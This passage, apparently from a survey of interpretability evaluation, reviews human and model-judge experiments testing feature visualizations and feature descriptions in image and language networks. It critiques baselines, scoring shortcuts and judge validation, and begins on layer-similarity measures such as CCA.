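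The experiment covered 18 units of InceptionV1. Five groups of 50 people took part online, each with different references:

- no references;
- nine synthesized images;
- nine top-activating photographs;
- five photographs and four synthesized images;
- nine photographs with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most.

People with no references were right 60% of the time. Those with synthesized images scored 67% (68% in the paper's abstract), and the other three groups scored 66 to 67%. All the explanations helped by about seven points, and synthesized images had no clear advantage even on the task that should have suited them best. Two of the researchers took the test and did only one to six points better, so inattention can't be the main reason for the participants' low scores.

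The 60% is the more surprising, because people who know nothing about a unit should be guessing. Zimmermann and colleagues tried simple rules to see what could produce it. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object scored 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area, such as blue sky. Neither rule uses information about the unit, yet people shown the best explanations scored only about four points higher.

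The 60% can't simply be carried over to the similar test of VITAL, since the score depends on the choice of units and photographs.

This experiment might underrate the explanations. A large square is a crude way to test a unit that responds to something small. In some trials the two copies activated the unit almost equally, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. Some units were easy, while accuracy on one was clearly below 50%. But none of this favours photographs over synthesized images, so the experiment still counts against the claim that synthesized images show causes better.

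### Larger networks

By 2023, image networks had become much larger and more accurate than InceptionV1. There were two reasons to hope that their units would be easier to understand. A larger network can spread its features over more units, so fewer units should be polysemantic. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, so they might use more familiar features.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with the original forced-choice task on 767 units from nine networks, which ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two networks had been trained on 400 million captioned images instead of about a million labelled photographs. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network. ConvNeXt and an ordinary vision transformer were somewhat harder to interpret than GoogLeNet,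 and no network was easier. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of 10 points, so it may have missed smaller ones, but they found no sign of the improvement people had hoped for.

Photographs were again more helpful than synthesized images in all seven networks where the researchers tried both. They left out the two vision transformers because they knew of no sound method for synthesizing images for them. Poor settings are unlikely to explain the result. The usual settings suit GoogLeNet, so the researchers adjusted how strongly the method favored varied images separately for each unit, and kept this low enough that the synthesized images activated the unit at least as strongly as the photograph that activated it most. Adversarial training made the synthesized images of a ResNet-50 significantly more helpful, which fits with such images looking more plausible, but photographs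 were still far more helpful.

People's confident answers were right more often than their less confident ones in almost every network when the references were photographs, but in at most two networks when the references were synthesized images.

### Less extreme photographs

Scores of 80 or 90% apply only to query images from the ends of the activation range. To test less extreme images, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment on two networks, a ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with captions. They kept the same kind of reference images but took the query images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles and the matching percentiles at the low end.

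Accuracy with photographs fell sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling as the task got harder. With synthesized images it was already close to 50% at the 99th percentile, so the researchers didn't test harder versions of the task. Units whose responses were easy to predict at the extremes did not reliably stay easy to predict when the task got harder.

A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit very strongly. Only about 13,000 of the roughly 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set activate it more. People who had seen nine synthesized images could hardly tell such a photograph from one near the bottom of the range. This is perhaps the most damaging result for feature visualization in the series, because most of the images a unit responds to in ordinary use are less extreme than these.

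The harder test is arguably unfair. For a unit like the ResNet-50 channel that Oikarinen and Weng found, references showing snow can't help anyone recognize a dog. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activations of 15 units were distributed around a single peak that tapered off smoothly, without a separate bump at the top. They took this as a sign that the units behave in the same way across the range, but the content of the photographs can change gradually while the number at each level falls smoothly. Even if such a change explains the drop in accuracy, the problem would be that the references show only part of what the unit does, rather than that the participants did poorly.

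A more detailed test asks people to predict the activation itself. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) did this in a small study that initially had 21 participants. They saw five photographs that strongly activated a sparse autoencoder feature, with each patch's activation marked as low, medium or high. They then marked 16 patches in each of ten more photographs, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random. This tests whether people can locate the feature and judge its strength, but it is slow. Participants took 25 minutes on average to complete the test for two features, one for bare branches and one for water.

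Cost limits all these experiments. The 2023 study cost about $12,000, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would require more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. To avoid this expense, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) replaces the participants with a measure of image similarity, and *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses a language model as the judge.

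### Scores without a useful explanation

Participants can sometimes choose the correct image in the forced-choice task without knowing what activates the unit. If the weakly activating references show ears of corn and one of the query images also shows corn, they can choose the other image. Some participants in the first laboratory experiment said afterwards that they had used this strategy, which is partly why Borowski and colleagues varied the references in their second experiment.

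Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much the shortcut helps. They took trials from the 2023 study and replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which give almost no information about what activates the unit. They kept the weakly activating references. If the task measured only people's understanding of what activates the unit, people should then have scored 50%.

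Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials). Both scores are significantly above 50%, and they differ from each other. So part of the score in the original experiment came from exclusion, and how much depends on the network.

Exclusion gives some knowledge of what a unit doesn't respond to, but this may matter little for the network's computation. Borowski and colleagues measured activations before ReLU, when they can still be negative. If corn gives a unit a strongly negative activation and blue sky a slightly negative one, ReLU turns both into zero, so the next layer receives the same value from the unit in both cases.

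Colin and colleagues argue that the baselines reverse an earlier ranking. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract 60 from the first score and 53 from the second, which puts the transformer ahead by 27 points to 23. (The first version of their paper gave its baseline as 53%, and the revised version gives 53.6% but keeps the 27.)

Subtraction is only one way to correct for a baseline, and it favours whichever network has the lower one. With a baseline of 60%, even perfect answers would gain only 40 points, while a baseline of 53% leaves room for 47. The alternative is to suppose that people know the answer in a share k of the trials and score the baseline b in the rest. Their total score is then

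p = k + (1 − k)b

and solving for k gives

k = (p − b) / (1 − b)

For ResNet-50 this is 23/40, and for ViT-B/32 it is 27/47:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Control baseline | 60% | 53% |
| Points above baseline | 23 | 27 |
| Share of the available room | 57.5% | 57.4% |

The ranking therefore depends on how the baseline is taken into account. ResNet-50 leads on raw scores, ViT-B/32 leads when the baselines are subtracted, and they tie when the difference is divided by the largest possible gain over the baseline. With the revised baseline of 53.6%, ViT-B/32's share falls slightly, to 56.9%. The baselines are also uncertain, and using the ends of their 95% confidence intervals gives a range of about 55 to 59% for both networks. This range doesn't account for any error in the scores of 83 and 80%.

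The formula may also be wrong, because it assumes that exclusion works equally well in trials people understand and trials they don't. Still, small differences between networks in this kind of test mean little unless each network has its own control. The reversal that Colin and colleagues describe is no better established than the original ranking.

The comparison between photographs and synthesized images is safer because both conditions use the same network. It isn't completely safe, because the weakly activating references are also synthesized in the synthesized condition, and people may find these harder to use for ruling out an answer. But people also did better with photographs in the second laboratory experiment when they saw only one strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones.

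### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong image to rule out, and used them to compare six vision transformers. Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised, meaning they learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on broad data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions.

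The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each model and tested the autoencoder's features instead of neurons. To get comparable features, they used the same 559 ImageNet photographs for every model and picked the three features that mattered most to the model's prediction for each photograph. They explained each feature with a MACO image, nine top-activating photographs, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature was active. After quality checks, the analysis covered about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

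In the pointing task, people saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be. The score depends on the heatmap of that photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

s = 0.5 · p/m if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

If the mean lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 35th percentile scores 0.25, a click at the 85th scores 0.75, and a click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1.

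Colin and colleagues call this scale "chance-anchored", and the first version of the paper stated that random clicks would score 0.5 on average for any feature. That is true only when m is 0.5. A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile. Clicks below the mean value score 0.25 on average and clicks above it 0.75, so the overall average is

0.25m + 0.75(1 − m) = 0.75 − 0.5m

If a feature is active in only one small spot, its mean might be at the 80th percentile, and random clicks would then score 0.35. The revised version omits the statement but still treats 0.5 as chance. The pointing task's baseline therefore varies between models, the same fault that Colin and colleagues found in the forced-choice task.

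People also don't click at random. In the covering experiment, a rule about the main object in the photograph scored 63% without any explanation. Clicking on the main object could easily score well here too, because the features mattered to the model's prediction and may often lie on that object. A group that clicked without seeing an explanation would show how much this raises scores, but Colin and colleagues seem to have run their control only on the forced-choice task.

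In the naming task, people wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers cut out the most active region of each of the nine photographs and used CLIP to measure how well the description matched those regions, which they call plausibility. A description written for a different feature scores about 0.19, and actual scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. They also measured agreement, the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

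Naming tests prediction less directly than pointing does. The nine regions come from the same photographs participants had just seen, so a high score means that the description fits the explanation, but the feature may still behave differently on new images. Using CLIP as the scorer could also have favoured CLIP as one of the models under test, but six other scoring models gave similar results, and CLIP did not rank first among the tested models.

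These are the results, with the pointing scores multiplied by 100:

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | 80.3 | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility of names | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between names | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

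All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on pointing, plausibility and agreement. On pointing, they trailed by 6 to 15 points. The plausibility gaps look tiny because the scale is short. With 0.19 as the zero point, SigLIP's plausibility score is about three quarters of ViT-B's.

The first version made the broader claim that every foundation model fell below the supervised models in general. This is literally true in the table, but ViT-S beat CLIP by only 0.6 points on pointing and DINOv3 by only 0.7. The first version also rounded DINOv3's score up to 80, which made the gap look even smaller. The reported significance tests compare the foundation models with ViT-B, not ViT-S. In the revised version, Colin and colleagues limit the claim to the supervised model of matching size, which the data support. ViT-B also beat the smaller ViT-S by nearly 6 points on pointing, so two supervised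 models can differ as much as a supervised model and a foundation model.

Participants were most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 scored lowest on pointing and agreement. Ranking the models by self-reported understanding alone would have put it first.

### Limits of the six-model comparison

The pointing task scores people's clicks against heatmaps, which are themselves estimates. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, all the scores fell, and the old and new rankings of the models had a rank correlation of 0.71. The researchers say the broad order was preserved, which seems fair, but small differences, such as those between ViT-S, CLIP and DINOv3, clearly shouldn't count.

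Colin and colleagues also looked for properties that might explain why some models are easier to interpret. The best candidate was locality, or how far a feature's activity is concentrated in a small area. They measured it with

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where x holds the n pixel values of the heatmap, ‖x‖₁ is their sum and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, values of (1, 1, 1, 1) give H = 0 and values of (1, 0, 0, 0) give H = 1. Across the six models, locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with pointing and 0.99 with plausibility.

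People plausibly find a feature easier to understand when it covers an ear than when it covers half the scene, but some of the correlation could reflect how easy the explanation is to read rather than anything about the model. Locality is calculated from the same type of heatmap that participants saw and that was used to score their clicks, and a sharp heatmap is a clearer hint.

The other correlations are weaker evidence. Models whose measure of broad similarity more closely matched people's judgments also tended to score higher on pointing, with a correlation of 0.84 and a reported p-value of 0.036. But with only six models and no ties, a correlation must be at least 0.886 to reach the usual 5% threshold in an exact test. The researchers also tested several properties against three scores each, which makes a chance correlation more likely.

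Six models are also too few to show that ability and interpretability are unrelated. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability is a poor guide to its interpretability, because none of the correlations with performance was significant. Yet all six correlations with classification and segmentation (marking out the objects in an image) were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. Only the correlations with a third task, grouping the parts of an object, were near zero. There could be a trade-off between ability and interpretability that the sample was too small to detect. DINOv3 is some evidence against one, since it is among the most capable of the six and its training explicitly encourages local features. It scored almost 9 points more than DINOv2 on pointing, but the two models also differ in other ways.

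All the test photographs came from ImageNet, which may favor models trained to sort photographs into labelled classes. Almost all the models were the same size, so the gap could be smaller or wider in larger models.

The main limitation for evaluating feature visualization is that every participant saw the MACO image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so the scores can't be used to tell whether the MACO image improved predictions, made no difference or made them worse. The earlier experiments suggest that most of the benefit came from the photographs, but those experiments used an older feature visualization method. Isolating the MACO image's effect would take separate groups for the MACO image alone, the photographs alone, and the photographs with heatmaps, plus a group that clicks without any explanation.

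## Using models as judges in place of people

Large networks have too many units to test each one with people. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, estimated that running the forced-choice experiment on every unit of 835 image networks would cost more than a billion dollars. They replaced the participants with a formula. Other researchers use a language model, which can also judge descriptions in words. With either method, researchers have to check that the automatic judge gives roughly the answers people would give, and that it bases them on the explanation.

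### The machine interpretability score

The score automates the forced-choice trial. A person with no better idea would pick the query image that looks more like the strongly activating references, and the formula does the same. Let E₊ be these strong references and E₋ the weak ones, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query q and the images in E. For each query, calculate

Δ(q) = s(q, E₊) − s(q, E₋)

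The probability of a right answer is then

p = σ(α[Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)])

where q₊ is the query that activates the unit strongly, q₋ is the other query, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and α sets how confident the answers are. The machine interpretability score, or MIS, is the average of p over 20 trials with different images.

The similarities come from DreamSim, which runs two images through several vision networks and takes the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors. Its developers tuned it on people's judgements of which images look alike. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted only α, using 5% of the units with human scores, and got 0.16. The formula as printed can't be quite right. Cosine similarities never exceed 1, so multiplying by 0.16 would keep p below about 0.66, yet some units score 0.99. Presumably the calculation divides by 0.16.

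Suppose a photograph of a terrier has an average similarity of 0.55 to the dog-face unit's strong references and 0.30 to its weak ones, and a photograph of a bridge has 0.35 and 0.40. The two values of Δ are 0.25 and −0.05, so p = σ(0.30/0.16), or about 0.87.

The human data came from the 2023 experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, who released the answers, with confidence ratings and reaction times, so that others could build judges like this one. When both scores were averaged over each network's units, the MIS correlated at 0.98 with the human scores. For individual units, the correlation was 0.80. Each unit's human score is based on only about 30 answers, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that this noise limits the correlation to about 0.82.

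Two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, did just as well on whole networks (0.98 and 0.99) but reached only about 0.5 and 0.7 on individual units. A judge can therefore rank networks correctly and still be unreliable on individual units.

The best evidence for the MIS comes from units that nobody had tested on people. In both GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, the researchers picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and ran the human experiment on them with 236 participants. People did significantly better on the high-scoring units than on randomly chosen ones, and significantly worse on the low-scoring units. The correlation between the scores and people's performance was 0.85, though choosing units from the two extremes tends to raise it.

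Scoring a whole network takes less than an hour on one graphics card, so the researchers could score more than 70 million units. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.54). In an exploratory comparison, sparse autoencoder features scored no better than the units of the original layer.

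The MIS measures how similar a unit's strongly activating images are to each other, and how similar its weakly activating images are. If q₋ closely resembles E₋, p rises even when the strong references carry no information. The judge can therefore succeed by exclusion, a strategy that Colin and colleagues measured in people, so the MIS needs the same kind of control baseline.

A high score can also mean only that a unit is simple. A ResNet-50 scored above chance before any training, apparently because its units responded to colour. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data and declined from then on. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors and later replaces them with more complex ones. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Mechanistic Interpretability* page, the group behind the MIS is now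 working on using it during training to make networks more interpretable. Such training could raise the score without making the network easier for people to understand, so people would need to test its units again.

### Descriptions in words

Many tools now describe a unit in words instead of pictures. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test such descriptions by turning them back into images. If the description of the dog-face unit is "dog's face", a text-to-image model generates a set of pictures of dogs' faces. The researcher runs these and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network and compares the unit's activations in two ways. One is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the measure that Görgün and colleagues used, here for generated images against control photographs. The other is the mean activation difference,

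MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on control photographs) / (standard deviation on control photographs)

Kopf and colleagues first checked the method on output units, where the correct description is the class name. Across four networks, the correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for randomly chosen names. They then compared three description methods on inner units of six networks. MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, not far from guessing, while CLIP-Dissect and INVERT mostly scored above 0.8. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its descriptions by maximizing AUC. Some of MILAN's low scores may be due to the image generator, which handles badly the descriptions MILAN often produces, such as "white areas". All the methods did worse on early layers, whose edges and textures are hard to put into words.

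CoSy tests whether the described thing activates the unit, but not what else does. "Cat" would therefore score highly as a description of InceptionV1's unit for cats and cars. The benchmark is still in use. *LINE* (2026) reports CoSy scores for a description method that also generates images of concepts, so once again the method resembles the test used to evaluate it.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, split the question into four for language models, with another language model as the judge:

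- **Clarity.** The judge writes new passages from the description. The score is |2·AUC − 1|, where the AUC compares the feature's activations on these passages with those on random text. The absolute value gives credit to a neuron that encodes a concept with negative activations.
- **Responsiveness.** The judge rates real passages 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the concept. After dropping the 1s, the researcher calculates the same score from the rest.
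- **Purity.** The researcher ranks the same real passages by activation and calculates the average precision, which falls when unrelated passages rank high. If only two passages express the concept and they rank first and third, the precision is 1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so purity is about 0.83.
- **Faithfulness.** The researcher changes the feature's activation while the model writes, and the judge rates whether the concept appears. If it appears in 10% of texts with the feature switched off and in 55% at the most effective setting, the score is (0.55 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.5.

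Different mistakes in a description can lower different scores. For example, one feature responded to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low because new passages about belts didn't activate the feature. A description that covers only one meaning of a polysemantic feature has low purity. Descriptions that scored well on simulation, an older single measure, were only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity.

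Puri and colleagues mostly used the cheaper GPT-4o mini as the judge and compared its ratings with those of GPT-4o. The two models gave the same rating to 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated 0, 79% of those it rated 2, and 45% of those it rated 1. Dropping the 1s therefore removes the least reliable ratings. But agreement between two OpenAI models is weak evidence that either model's ratings match people's. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) later adopted all four measures, also with a model as the judge.

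### Editing a feature and looking at the result

Two features can have nearly the same top-activating images. For example, in photographs of birds, one might respond to whether a bird has spots and the other to how dense the spots are. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues try to tell such features apart by changing a feature's value and turning the result back into an image.

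Let h be a vision transformer's vector for one patch of the image, and let z be the value of a sparse autoencoder feature there and w the feature's direction. To multiply the value by γ, they replace h with

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

Setting γ = 0 removes the feature, and setting γ = 4 makes it four times as strong. They add only the resulting change to the original vector, because rebuilding the whole vector from the autoencoder would also introduce reconstruction errors. They edit only the patches where the feature is most active, choosing at least four and enough to cover 80% of its total activation. The edited vectors then pass through the network's last layer and into a decoder, a separate network trained to rebuild an image from patch vectors.

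In one example, the top-activating images showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have been about the tail's position or about flight. Increasing the feature made the tail whiter.

To test whether such images help, Gu and colleagues built a hard version of the forced-choice task. They picked 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and network, leaving out features that were active too often, almost never, or mostly in the background. Each feature has five pairs of new photographs. The two photographs in a pair are more alike overall than 99% of random pairs, but one activates the feature at most 15% as strongly as the other. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, sees an explanation and has to name the photograph with the higher activation. NABirds and CUB are bird datasets, and the table gives the judge's accuracy in percent for each kind of explanation:

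| Dataset and network | Text | Top-activating images | Top-activating and edited images | Top- and low-activating images | All three kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
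| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Low-activating images helped much more than edited ones. Adding them to the top-activating images raised accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Adding edited images as well raised it by another 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight rows. In the eighth, ImageNet with DINOv3, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and adding edited images to the top-activating images alone lowered it by 3.3. Each row has 5,000 pairs, so a change of half a point could easily be chance, but a fall of 3.3 points probably isn't.

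Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's broad categories make the task easier, which would explain a small gain but not a loss. A more likely cause is that the edits often fail to change the feature as intended. When the researchers ran the edited images back through the network, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. In the other cases, the judge saw an image labelled as an increase or decrease when the feature had not changed that way.

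The edits worked better for features of the extra token that gathers information about the whole image, with 87.0% moving the right way. The decoder can't use this token, so the researchers traced each of its features back to the patch features that were both active and influential, and edited those together. They also tried moving the patch vectors straight along the gradient. At the larger of two strengths, this raised the target by 342.5 inside the network, but after the image was decoded and re-encoded, the target was 18.5 below its starting value. Editing 256 patch features with the same total change raised the target by 99.8 inside the network and by 33.9 after decoding and re-encoding. As with unconstrained feature visualization, following the gradient alone produced a change that the network responded to, but the effect was lost when the change was turned into an image. The researchers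 did not run the GPT-5.6-Terra test on these whole-image features.

The benchmark has no condition without an explanation, which matters most for the low scores. Text explanations scored around 60% on the birds and cars, and people in the covering experiment scored 60% with no references at all. That was a different task, but GPT-5.6-Terra might also score above 50% without an explanation by picking the photograph with the larger or clearer bird. Scores also depend greatly on which features are chosen, so explanations should be compared on the same ones. In two smaller experiments with 200 NABirds features each, top-activating images with coloured-in active regions scored 70.6% in one and 63.4% in the other.

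Prediction was still more informative than the alternatives. On 200 features, the researchers scored text descriptions made from each set of images by how well they matched the active regions. CLIP similarity stayed between 0.202 and 0.204 whichever images the descriptions came from, and a measure of overlap with the active regions showed no consistent trend. CLIP may be too coarse for details such as the colour of a tail. The judge scored 72.9% when shown all the images directly and 67.1% when given a one-sentence description of them, so a sentence can lose much of what the images contain.

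### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

For language models the usual explanation is a sentence such as "mentions of dogs", and the usual judge is another language model. Researchers at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023. The judge reads the explanation and predicts the feature's activation on every token of some passages. If aᵢ is the true activation on token i and bᵢ the predicted one, the score is their Pearson correlation,

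r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

where ā and b̄ are the averages.

Predicting the activation on every token takes a lot of compute, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two tests that need less. In detection, the judge gets a whole passage and classifies whether it contains what the explanation describes. In fuzzing, some of the tokens are marked, and the judge classifies whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Researchers often score both tests by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on activating passages and the accuracy on non-activating ones, so guessing gives 0.5.

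Test passages are hard to choose when a feature is rarely active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens. About 90% of random 1,000-token samples would contain neither, and a judge could get everything right on those samples by always predicting zero activation. Researchers therefore add passages that strongly activate the feature, but how they select and present these passages can reveal the answer.

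### Rules that never read the explanation

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such clues in public evaluation data. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of language-model features, stores the results of fuzzing tests. In an activating passage, its code marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. A non-activating passage has no active tokens, so the code marks n random tokens instead, where n is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. This average includes the many active tokens below the 30% threshold, so non-activating passages get more marks than activating ones, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

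A rule can exploit this by answering "no" if a passage has exactly n marks and "yes" otherwise. On 1,001 stored tests of 500 features from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had served as judges. It uses no information about the feature or the explanation, though Chen has to supply n. A second rule, which uses only a test's marks and is not given n, scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the judges. On 27 tests of a newer model, Gemma, the evidence was too weak to show that the second rule outperforms the judges.

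Simulation data have similar clues. Neuronpedia's stored passages are mostly 17 tokens long with the strongest activation in the middle, so predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest gave an average correlation of 0.732. OpenAI's data files for 400 neurons list the five most activating passages first. Predicting 1 throughout those five and 0 elsewhere scored 0.227, while GPT-4 scored 0.160 using the explanations. GPT-4 had no access to the order of the passages, so it couldn't have used this clue.

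Judges don't necessarily use a clue just because it is in the data. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that marks followed the same pattern in both kinds of passage. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of one original judge, Llama-3.1-70B, changed by only 0.001. The other original judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have relied on the position of the marks. It accepted activating passages 24 points less often when the middle token was unmarked, though those passages may also have been harder.

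Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score from rules that ignore the explanation, and next to the judge's own score with an explanation taken from another feature. The score counts as evidence about the explanation only if

score with the real explanation > best rule ≥ score with a shuffled explanation

A judge can pass this test. Chen cut passages from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere, and used as the judge Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, while always guessing the middle token scored 0.003. The open model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

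None of this shows that published rankings are wrong. A clue that raises every feature's score equally leaves the order unchanged, and removing the clues from the marks hardly changed the gap between two published autoencoders. Chen's test for harm to rankings, on 49 features, found none. But the test was weak. When Chen planted a clue in half of the features, the test missed the problem in all 200 attempts.

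### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Even a careful judge may give a high score to a feature that reflects nothing the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on models with random weights, then scored explanations of the features from both. Under some conditions, the average scores were similar.

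A random network still gives the same word similar vectors wherever it appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "dog", and "the word dog" is a correct explanation of it. Autoencoders may still find something real in trained networks. The features there looked more abstract, especially in later layers, and a preliminary measure of how varied each feature's activating tokens were detected this difference. But a high average score doesn't show that the features reflect learned computation, and a comparison with shuffled explanations can't reveal the problem, because the original explanations are true. Researchers need a random network as a separate control, much as they do for attribution maps.

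### Validating a judge

A researcher who wants to use a model as a judge could proceed as follows:

1. Collect human answers on randomly chosen units, and set any free parameters on a small part of them. Compare the judge with people on the rest, unit by unit, and estimate how high the correlation could go given the noise in the human answers.
2. Use the judge to pick new units that it rates very high and very low, and test people on those.
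3. Check the judge on units with a known answer, such as class outputs, with both right and wrong descriptions.
4. Run every test again with no explanation and with one from another unit. For image references, also use uninformative ones from the middle of the unit's range. Then look for simple rules that could produce the score, such as counting marks or choosing the larger object.
5. Score an untrained network of the same design.
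6. Include examples with moderate activation, and give separate results for the features that are active most. Zhang and Wang found that the features contributing most to a layer's total activation tend to be harder to interpret, which a plain average over thousands of features would hide.
7. Repeat the comparison with a second judge. In the ratings that Zhou and colleagues collected, GPT-5.4 agreed with people about the clearest method but put the other two in the opposite order.
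8. Record the judge's exact version and save its answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash was no longer available when Chen wanted to rerun it, and the model that took its place scored the rebuilt tests differently from the originals.

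## Comparing the representations of two networks

A researcher who understands the dog-face unit in one network will want to know whether other networks represent dogs in the same way. Comparing networks unit by unit is awkward because they rarely have the same number of units, and the order of the units is arbitrary. Layer-level similarity measures compare whole representations instead. Each measure takes two tables, X and Y, and gives a single number. The tables hold the activations of one layer from each network on the same n inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit.

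A small example shows how the main measures differ. The inputs are four photographs, of a dog indoors, a dog outdoors, a cat indoors and a cat outdoors. The layer [a, b] has two units. One separates dogs from cats, with activations a = (1, 1, −1, −1), and the other separates indoors from outdoors, with b = (1, −1, 1, −1). The layer [3a, b] carries the same information but responds three times as strongly to the species. Rotating [a, b] by 45 degrees gives a layer with units (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. The first unit has activations (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41), so it responds most to the dog indoors and least to the cat outdoors.

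Each of these units has an average activation of zero. Real units don't, so researchers subtract each unit's average before using the formulas below.

### Four measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives every unit in both layers a weight, and finds the weights for which the two weighted sums correlate most highly across the inputs. It then finds another pair of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. If the correlations are ρ₁ to ρₘ, a common summary is

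CCA = (1/m) Σ ρᵢ²

Since the weights can take any value, any invertible linear transformation of a layer leaves the score unchanged. For example, the layer [a, b] scores 1 when compared with either [3a, b] or a rotation of itself.

This freedom becomes a problem when there are few inputs. After subtracting the mean, a unit's activations on n inputs have only n − 1 free values, so a layer with n − 1 independent units can reproduce any pattern exactly. Two such layers always get a CCA of 1, even if they are unrelated. In the example, three units per layer would be enough for this to happen.

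CCA also gives a direction with little variance as much weight as one with a lot. Let c = (1, −1, −1, 1), and compare [a, 0.01b] with [a, 0.01c]. One direction matches perfectly and the other not at all, so CCA is 0.5, even though the two layers differ only slightly. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first reduces each layer to the directions in which its activations vary most, then applies CCA. Keeping only the top direction in this example gives a score of 1. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) kept ten directions in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*.

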